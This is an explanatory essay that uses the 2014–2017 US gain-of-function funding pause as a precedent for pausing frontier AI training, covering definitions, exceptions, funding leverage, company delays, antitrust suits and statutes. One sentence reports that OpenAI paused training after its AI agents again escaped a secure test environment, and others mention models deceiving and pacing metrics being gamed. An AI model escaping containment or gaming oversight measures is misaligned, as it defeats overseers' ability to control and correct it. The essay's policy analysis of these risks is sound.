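# The 2014–2017 US gain-of-function funding pause as a precedent for pausing frontier AI training

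## Why the US paused some virus research in 2014, and what pausing AI training would mean

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Officials promised to review the risks and benefits in less than a year. The pause lasted three years and two months, until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule for judging such projects case by case.

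Some AI researchers and campaigners want a similar pause in AI training, meaning a deliberate, temporary halt to the computations that produce the most capable new models. The virus case matters to them and to their opponents because it shows a pause from start to finish. The US government stopped research that its own agencies had paid for and thought valuable, reviewed the danger, and let the work resume under new conditions.

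### Gain-of-function research

In its broad sense, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives pest-resistant crops and microbes that make human insulin as examples of work that raises little concern. Geneticists use such experiments, along with experiments that remove a property, to find out what a gene does. The vast majority of gain-of-function experiments raise no significant safety concern, according to the 2016 draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*. The draft came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the federal advisory committee that led the review during the pause.

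The dispute was about a small subset of gain-of-function experiments, those expected to make a virus more transmissible or more virulent. In the policy debate, "gain-of-function" came to mean only these experiments. Epstein (2025) observes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that having both a broad and a narrow meaning for the term complicated US policy for a decade.

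The U.S. Government (2014) gave the standard reasons for doing this work in a list of frequently asked questions from November 2014. Influenza viruses change constantly in nature. If researchers know which changes make a strain more dangerous, they may be able to predict whether wild strains could evolve the same way, and which vaccines or drugs would help against them. The same knowledge lets health agencies judge the pandemic potential of a newly discovered virus.

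Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who became the best-known critic, doubted that laboratory findings reliably predict how viruses behave in the wild. His example, described in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, was a drug-resistant flu that had spread around the world a few years earlier. Virologists had already studied its key mutation and found that it weakened the virus, but as the strain evolved in the wild, the same mutation became an advantage. One failed prediction doesn't show how often such predictions fail, but it is relevant to the main benefit that funders claimed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a flu researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied that his own experiments had already produced usable advice, such as that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine.

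### The bird flu studies of 2011–12

The controversy began with experiments by two teams, one led by Kawaoka and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands. They studied H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it but did not pass from person to person. The teams wanted to learn whether it could become transmissible through the air between mammals. They tested this in ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, and found that it could. An H5N1 pandemic therefore looked biologically possible, which was worth knowing. But laboratories now held viruses that could spread this way, and two manuscripts described how the teams had made them.

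In late 2011 US officials asked the NSABB to review the manuscripts. The board, which had no legal power over publication, first advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the papers with certain details removed. In March 2012 it changed its mind and backed full publication of revised versions, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told Undark that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication at the board's meeting. Epstein concludes from the affair that the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic pathogen.

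Researchers had meanwhile paused some of this work voluntarily. On 20 January 2012, 39 scientists from around the world, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to work leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The halt lasted about a year. They ended it in January 2013 with a letter saying its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as quoted in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A small field could evidently stop without an order. But the people whose work had stopped also decided when conditions were good enough to restart, and "close to being met" was a loose standard.

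One thing they were waiting for was a government rule, which HHS issued on 21 February 2013. It applied to proposals expected to produce H5N1 viruses that could spread among mammals by respiratory droplets. Each proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that it address an important public health question, that no safer method could answer that question, and that the safety and security risks be manageable. Department-level reviewers, above the agency that wanted to fund the work, could then issue a final refusal or let the agency decide whether to fund the project.

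Epstein considers the most important criterion to be the first, which required that the virus be able to evolve naturally. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, the laboratory is the only probable source of the outbreak that the research is meant to guard against, so the experiment carries the risk without the benefit.

In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China. Every later US policy on such research kept the same structure of trigger, criteria and higher review. The kind of rule that ended the funding pause therefore existed in outline about twenty months before the pause began, but even after the extension it covered only two bird flus and research funded by HHS.

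### The accidents of 2014

Nothing in that framework had visibly failed when the government reopened the question. What changed was the news from its own laboratories.

In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved anthrax samples to lower-security laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead. The agency recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that the chance of any exposure had been very small. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to Congress that July, CDC director Thomas Frieden chiefly blamed the lack of an approved written plan that senior staff had reviewed. He also disclosed that the CDC's influenza laboratory had that spring contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The recipients discovered the mistake in May,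 but Frieden did not hear of it until July. In August the CDC (2014) summarised its own inquiry, which found that the virus had stayed under suitable containment throughout and that reporting was slow partly because staff did not understand their reporting duties.

On 1 July, Food and Drug Administration employees clearing a laboratory before a move found vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box in a refrigerator on the NIH campus, which is not one of the two places in the world that officially hold the virus. The box probably dated from the 1950s, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*.

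None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but the U.S. Government gave them as its reason for the funding pause, explaining that they had led it to reassess the balance of risk and benefit. The inference is sound but limited. If the country's premier laboratories lose track of dangerous material, an escape from any laboratory is probably more likely than people had assumed, and that likelihood is one factor in the risk of making a more dangerous virus. The accidents gave no evidence about the other factors, such as how far an enhanced virus would spread or how much the research was worth.

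### Two statements, one summer

On 14 July 2014, eighteen people, most of them academics, issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring more than twice a week on average in American laboratories. An accident with a newly created "potential pandemic pathogen" would be more serious, they argued, because the outbreak might be impossible to control. New influenza strains, once established in people, had historically infected a quarter or more of the world's population within two years. The group wanted the creation of such pathogens curtailed until someone had made a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits and had compared the experiments with safer approaches. They suggested following the model of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists proposed rules for their own work on recombinant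 DNA.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already published part of the ethical case in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They invoked the Nuremberg Code, the postwar standard for research on human subjects, under which an experiment that endangers life must at least promise humanitarian benefits. They extended this principle from trial volunteers to everyone an escaped virus might reach.

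A group called Scientists for Science replied two weeks later. It had 36 signatories at first, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. They said they were confident that research on dangerous pathogens can be done safely, and called it essential for understanding, preventing and treating disease. They thought the best protection was well-run and well-staffed facilities, not limits on the types of experiment. They rejected the Asilomar comparison because recombinant DNA research had been largely unregulated in 1975, while pathogen research already went through several layers of review. They also thought risk-benefit analyses were hard to get right, because research results are often unexpected and build up over years.

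Both groups started from uncertainty. The Cambridge signatories wanted an assessment before the experiments because nobody knew the size of a possibly uncontrollable harm. Their opponents thought an assessment was a poor condition for allowing the work, because nobody could know the benefits in advance either. They did accept that outside experts might assess specific experiments in existing laboratories, at a meeting overseen by a neutral body such as the National Academy of Sciences.

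The two camps were less united than their names suggest, so counting signatures would have been a poor guide to support for a halt. Imperiale signed both statements. He and a co-author, also a Cambridge signatory, wrote in a comment reproduced in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that neither had supported a moratorium. Undark found that the Cambridge meeting had split on whether to ask for one, which helps explain why its members settled on wording that stressed assessment. When the pause came in October, Lipsitch welcomed it, but Arturo Casadevall, another original Cambridge signatory, called it "a knee-jerk reaction" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Ian Lipkin, who had signed the other camp's statement, thought that some gain-of-function work was necessary and some was not, and wanted guidelines before anyone proposed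 such experiments on Ebola.

### Frontier training runs

A pause on AI training would stop a computation called a training run. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run finds these weights automatically. A frontier training run produces a new model at least as capable as the best existing ones.

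The training run begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, which is a word or part of one. Software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This is repeated over trillions of fragments, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, for weeks or months. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, none of which its developers specified individually.

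The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. In the first chatbots, this stage was relatively small and mainly made the model helpful and polite. Developers have since put far more computation into it, which has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and long independent tasks. They can also apply it again to a model they pretrained months earlier, so they do not always need to pretrain a new model to get a more capable one.

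Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI training, out of revenue and investors' money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, and frontier runs have grown much larger since. American gain-of-function research, by contrast, has historically depended on the NIH, so in 2014 officials could halt most of it by withholding grants.

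People who want a training pause give several reasons. Developers can forecast fairly well how a bigger training run will lower a model's prediction error, but they are much less able to forecast which abilities will appear, including ones that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their methods for making a model pursue what they intend, and for noticing when it does not, are imperfect. Once someone steals or publishes a model's weights, no one can take them back. Each company also fears that rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. Opponents of a pause answer that it would delay benefits in medicine and science and favour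 whoever ignores it.

Training a frontier AI model resembles the virus research paused in 2014 because the work itself creates the thing people fear, and its makers learn how dangerous it is partly by making it. But an enhanced virus does harm by escaping the laboratory, whereas a company trains a model so that the public can use it. Good containment, which Scientists for Science relied on for protection, can therefore only help before the model is released.

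### The funding pause in dates

- 17 October 2014: The U.S. Government (2014) announces the funding pause, to last until it adopts a new policy, with the goal of finishing in less than a year.
- 22 October 2014: The NSABB receives its charge, which is to advise on the design of a risk-benefit assessment and to recommend how to evaluate proposed studies.
- December 2014: The National Academies hold the first of two public symposia.
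- May 2016: The NSABB delivers its recommendations, a month after the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivers the risk-benefit assessment.
- 9 January 2017: The White House publishes guidance for review by each department. Adopting it, as HHS explained, would satisfy the requirements for lifting the pause.
- 19 December 2017: Following the new HHS rule, the P3CO framework (short for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight), NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ends the pause.

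A pause on AI training would test whether stopping, reviewing, and then resuming under a rule can work again when a private company pays for the training run and plans to sell the resulting product.

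## Choosing the power that stops the work

The US government halted gain-of-function research in 2014 by withholding federal funding, which supported most of the work, rather than by banning experiments. No agency has that leverage over frontier AI training, so a training pause would have to rely on some other power.

### How the funding pause bound researchers

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government announced that, "effective immediately", it would release no new money for projects that met its definition. The pause needed no statute because agencies already had discretion over which research to fund.

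The announcement's effect on a laboratory depended on who was paying and on what terms. A contract buys a service, and the government can usually order a contractor to stop. By November it had stopped the contract work that met its criteria, according to the U.S. Government's FAQ. A grant supports a scientist's own project, and officials asked grant recipients only for a voluntary pause.

NIH could back that request by withholding money. *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), its notice to applicants from the same day, ruled out "continuation funding" as well as new awards. NIH normally pays multi-year grants in yearly instalments, so a scientist who carried on could expect to lose funding when the next instalment was due. The agency could still decide ongoing awards case by case. It also kept accepting applications for the paused experiments and did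 not let them lower an application's scientific score, which made the work easier to restart.

Scientists without federal funding were asked, but not required, to pause. A company, a foundation or a foreign government could lawfully pay for the same experiments throughout the pause, and the NSABB later called for oversight regardless of the source of funds. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, raised the possibility that the work would move to countries with fewer restrictions.

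The field was small. NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funded most of this research, wrote to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. It had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year alone. Even so, Shea considered the funding pause an unusual method. Since 2001 the government had mostly responded to fears that biology would be misused by issuing guidance and letting institutions review their own projects.

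Very little of this leverage through funding carries over to AI, because the leading companies pay for their own training. They are in the same position as privately funded virologists in 2014, whom the government could only ask to pause.

### One company's own decision

A company can delay its own training run as quickly as an agency can withhold a grant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, delayed a training run in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

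Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

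More than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that advance Anthropic's models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Dozens had moved earlier. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), their tasks include finding and fixing vulnerabilities, building tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning up training data, and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own.

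Much of the company's work continues. Customers can still use the existing models. Smaller-scale research also continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A company whose pretraining is delayed can also apply more reinforcement learning to models it has already pretrained.

Along with the delay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei is trying to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors.

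Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic judges that progress itself. The flu researchers who voluntarily stopped work in 2012 also decided for themselves when to resume, and their 60-day halt lasted about a year. Letting the people who paused decide when to resume does not always make a pause shorter, but it gives outsiders no say in the standard for resuming.

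Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether such a delay changes anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would be a better safeguard, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could in principle confirm that a run has not started. It is harder to determine whether delaying the run matters, and one forecasting group thinks it will put off dangerous capabilities by only days.

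The cost to Anthropic is unclear. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, so investors did not visibly punish the delay. But one day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he would like a law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei won't accept the longer wait unless rivals do too. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

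A commenter on the LessWrong post argued the opposite, using invented odds. Suppose things go well with 80% probability if the more careful company leads, and 60% if a rival does. The careful company would then make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. This assumes that the rival would take the lead soon enough to matter and that the first company is that much safer. Companies have an obvious interest in believing the second assumption. The argument also leaves out any effect that one company's halt might have on governments or rivals.

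### An agreement among companies

If all the leading companies stopped together, none would fall behind the others. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a joint six-month pause that was public and verifiable, and for governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly.

No government stepped in when the companies carried on. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company that July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not commit to the letter's terms. A six-month pause might therefore have required little change to OpenAI's plans, but the company still did not agree to one.

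In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 2023 signatories did plan to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, but they had no body ready to do that work, whereas in 2014 officials announced the funding pause and the review together.

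Interest in a joint slowdown returned in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he said this did not mean halting training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

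Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued. Their complaint accuses the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition.

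American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, which could include jointly deciding to produce less or to improve a product more slowly. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The AI plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and it is far from obvious that several executives make one by publicly praising the same essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. That statement asked for government action, so it seems weak evidence of a private deal.

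The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. On the plaintiffs' theory, that pause was lawful, and so was Anthropic's delay in November. The same measures become legally risky when a company adopts them in return for a rival's promise, even though that promise would let the company pause for longer without losing ground to the rival.

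Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. To enable the talks, officials would not have to take part, but they would have to grant a narrow waiver from antitrust law. The waiver would let companies discuss a joint pause without fear of this kind of suit, but it would not oblige any of them to agree to one or to stay in it. The flu researchers of 2012 needed no waiver because they were not selling competing products.

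On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), though officials were considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Audits and board oversight would not stop a training run unless someone also had the power to act on what the auditors found.

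OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested a more direct commitment. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be better than nothing but worry that companies could game the measure. Pachocki concedes that it would miss progress outside pretraining.

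Some critics distrust any pace that the industry sets for itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown could protect the leader's position. The safety argument isn't wrong for that reason, but customers and smaller competitors have reason to want someone else to set the terms.

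### A statute

A statute could bind every developer in the country, whoever pays for the training, so it could cover privately funded work, which the funding pause did not. It would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order have not made a private agreement.

The drawback of legislation is that it takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the big AI companies' code. A bill that takes two years to pass could come several generations of models too late.

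Presidents can act faster but have weaker powers over private research. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs. The order gave the government no authority to halt a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Amodei now wants Congress to create that authority. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials could stop models that reached certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. To provide evidence for these decisions, he also proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed third parties, and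 evaluators inside each company.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block but expects officials to face contested judgements each time, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. It also wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

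The bills that Amodei backs in the same essay are much narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They aim to restrain China by limiting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and would not let officials stop a training run in the United States.

Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A company could still finish training the model first. The ban would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would do much less about a model stolen before release or one that its developer uses internally to build a more capable successor.

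Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI*, so these bills' chances of passing may change. States could also act first. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm.

The 2014 funding pause took effect in a day because agencies had held discretion over grants for decades. Congress could give a pause on AI training some of that speed by authorising an agency in advance to halt training runs under stated conditions. The law would take time to pass, but the agency could then act on the day it saw a reason to. Congress would also have to specify how a company could appeal and when an order would lapse. Ordering a company to stop spending its own money raises more such questions than withholding a grant, which nobody is entitled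 to, and companies would probably challenge the first order in court.

### Conditions on government contracts

In 2014, the first work to stop was contract work, and those contracts paid for the virology experiments that worried officials. The government also has contracts with AI companies, but most of them pay for using models or building tools with them. If the government cancelled one of these, it would lose a service, but the training would continue.

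Officials could instead make a pause a condition of doing business with the government. They might be able to do this without a new statute, though a court could ask how a company's research relates to the goods it sells. Government contracts are also small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of one of those contracts.

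Companies can also refuse contract conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although this put its Pentagon contract at risk. Companies would find it even harder to accept a condition that set them back by months. Contracts are better suited to smaller demands, such as access for inspectors or notice before a large run begins. Conditions on the big cloud providers might have more effect, because they have far more federal business and own many of the data centres, but those companies would resist too.

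### Chips and data centres

Frontier training uses chips housed in large data centers that consume a lot of electricity. Few companies can supply these chips, and the data centers are hard to hide, so a government that cannot stop the work by withholding funding might try to restrict access to the hardware instead.

Blocking new chip sales would resemble the funding pause, since both withhold new resources without taking back those already provided. But a company could keep training on the chips it already had, whereas a scientist without new money soon has to stop. Blocking sales would therefore limit the size of future training runs long before it stopped any. A halt to building data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would have the same delayed effect.

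Shutting existing data centres would be quick, but the chips that train models also serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power from research to customers instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's worked example, a company cuts the share it uses for research into more capable models from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company keeps its chips and has more to sell, which should make the change easier to accept than a shutdown.

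The scheme slows development without stopping it. The auditor would also have to tell capabilities research from safety research and ordinary service, though the three can look alike from outside. The scheme needs a law or an agreement behind it, because owning a chip does not oblige anyone to disclose how they use it. Hardware control is therefore mainly a way to enforce a pause that another authority has ordered.

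Hardware may be Washington's only leverage over developers abroad. No American statute can directly stop a training run in China, but export controls can limit the chips available for one. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long domestic pause could erase it. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and fewer advances to steal. That should reduce the problem, but Chinese developers also do their own research, which they could continue throughout an American pause.

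## Defining what is paused and granting exceptions

The US government defined the paused research in two sentences, and nearly every phrase led to a dispute. The first barred agencies from releasing new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to give influenza, MERS or SARS viruses enhanced pathogenicity (ability to cause disease) or enhanced transmissibility in mammals by the respiratory route. The second exempted studies of naturally occurring strains, unless scientists could expect their tests to make those strains more dangerous.

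### The wording of the 2014 definition

Under the phrase "reasonably anticipated", the pause applied according to a project's foreseeable results, whatever the scientists wanted to create. Shea therefore described the scope too narrowly in telling Congress that it covered projects whose "intent" was to enhance a virus. A scientist studying drug resistance also had to stop if a more dangerous virus was a foreseeable by-product. But the announcement did not specify how likely the result had to be. Casadevall pointed out in Scientific American that viruses mutate all the time, which makes it hard to tell how much deliberate change should count. The government answered that funding officers and researchers would decide this for each grant.

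The list of three viruses was easier to apply, because an official can check a virus's name without predicting anything. The U.S. Government chose these three because they threaten human health and could cause a pandemic by spreading through the air. The list covered every influenza virus, including ordinary seasonal strains, but not Ebola, which was then spreading in West Africa. Lipsitch objected that a name is a poor guide to danger. According to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for 22 October, he told the board that concern should depend on transmissibility, virulence and novelty together. The announcement also did not specify whether "SARS viruses" included the bat viruses related to SARS.

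Enhancing either a virus's transmissibility or its pathogenicity was enough to bring a project under the funding pause. Lipsitch thought this was a mistake, because a virus that makes a laboratory worker very ill but does not spread cannot start a pandemic. Dennis Dixon of NIH added that transmissibility is easy to identify but pathogenicity is harder.

Whether a virus is "enhanced" also depends on which existing virus it is compared with, and the definition did not name one. Kawaoka told the board that his laboratory had developed an H5N1 virus that grew well enough to help manufacturers produce vaccine. It was slightly more harmful to mice than the natural virus, and his laboratory had voluntarily suspended the work. The vaccine virus was enhanced compared with natural H5N1, but it was a minor case compared with the viruses that had alarmed people in 2011.

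Officials cared about danger to humans but wrote "mammals" because nobody can test such viruses on people. At the same meeting, Daniel Perez, a University of Maryland virologist, stressed that researchers had made viruses transmissible in ferrets and similar animals, not in humans. Marcelle Layton, a board member, replied that the experiments had little benefit if the results did not carry over to humans. Kawaoka asked why anyone worried about animal experiments if animals were a poor guide. Both were right that the benefit and the danger depend on animal results carrying over to humans. But some animals are better guides than others to how a virus behaves in humans, and the definition treated mice and ferrets alike.

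The sentence on naturally occurring strains was meant to protect surveillance, the routine collection and testing of flu viruses from people and animals, but it didn't reassure the people who did that work. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, whose hospital takes part in the World Health Organization's flu monitoring, feared that laboratories around the world would stop until they had consulted their funding officers. She said the pause also covered studies of how flu escapes vaccines. Bill Sheridan of the drug company BioCryst warned that developers must test whether a virus can become resistant to a new drug. If officials treated those tests as gain-of-function research, he argued, nobody could develop an antiviral under existing rules.

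Critics of the research also thought the definition was too broad. Lipsitch called the inclusion of surveillance an overreach, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, wanted officials to narrow the wording if it covered surveillance or antiviral development. Supporters and opponents of the pause could therefore have agreed on a narrower definition, but officials had announced theirs five days before the board met.

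### Exclusions and exceptions

The U.S. Government clarified some of this in its November FAQ. It said surveillance should continue unless the work involved altering natural samples in ways that made them more dangerous. The funding pause did not cover computer models, or experiments on isolated genes that produced no virus able to infect and multiply.

These exclusions let some laboratories keep working on the same questions. During the funding pause, Kawaoka's group used a system without live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. When the pause ended, he planned to propose testing the findings in live virus. The work done during the pause was less dangerous, but it also gave the group a list of experiments to try afterward. NIH officials could also redirect a proposed project toward experiments that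 the definition did not cover.

The head of the funding agency could grant an exception for covered work by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". A scientist applied through the officer in charge of the grant. Agency staff first decided whether the pause applied at all, then whether the project might meet the standard for an exception, and only then sent it to the agency's head.

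Kenneth Berns, a board member, worried that without a narrower definition some officers would be reluctant to allow anything questionable. Christopher Park of the State Department thought senior officials would make the decisions more consistent, and warned the board that every attempt at a definition has perverse effects. His point about senior officials applied only to exceptions, because officers still decided first whether a project fell within the definition. If they judged that it didn't, the project never reached the agency's head.

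### How many projects stopped

In November 2014 the U.S. Government reported that NIH had "initially identified" 18 projects that might include covered experiments. These are the 18 grants or contracts that Shea counted. In December 2017 Francis Collins told reporters that the funding pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had later received money through exceptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

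The totals differ partly because they count different things. The 18 were projects that NIH suspected fell under the pause. It was still asking the scientists for details, and the FAQ warned that the number could change. Collins's 21 were the projects that NIH had stopped. Some of the original 18 may have dropped out and others joined, so officials did not necessarily just find three more.

NIH granted exceptions quickly at first, approving seven by 18 December 2014, five for MERS research and two for flu. If the ten exceptions Collins reported include those seven, officials granted only three more in the next three years. The other eleven projects stayed blocked until the pause ended.

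An exception rate of nearly half suggests either that the definition was too broad or that officials applied "urgently necessary" generously. The MERS projects suggest that the definition was too broad. Neither total shows whether it was too narrow in other respects, because projects that officials judged to be outside the definition needed no exception and would not be among the 21.

### The MERS mouse projects

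MERS had infected hundreds of people in the Middle East and killed many of them. Scientists wanted to test vaccines and drugs against it in small animals, but ordinary mice don't get ill from the virus, so several groups were trying to develop a version of the virus that would sicken them. The definition covered this work because it aimed to make the virus cause more disease in a mammal.

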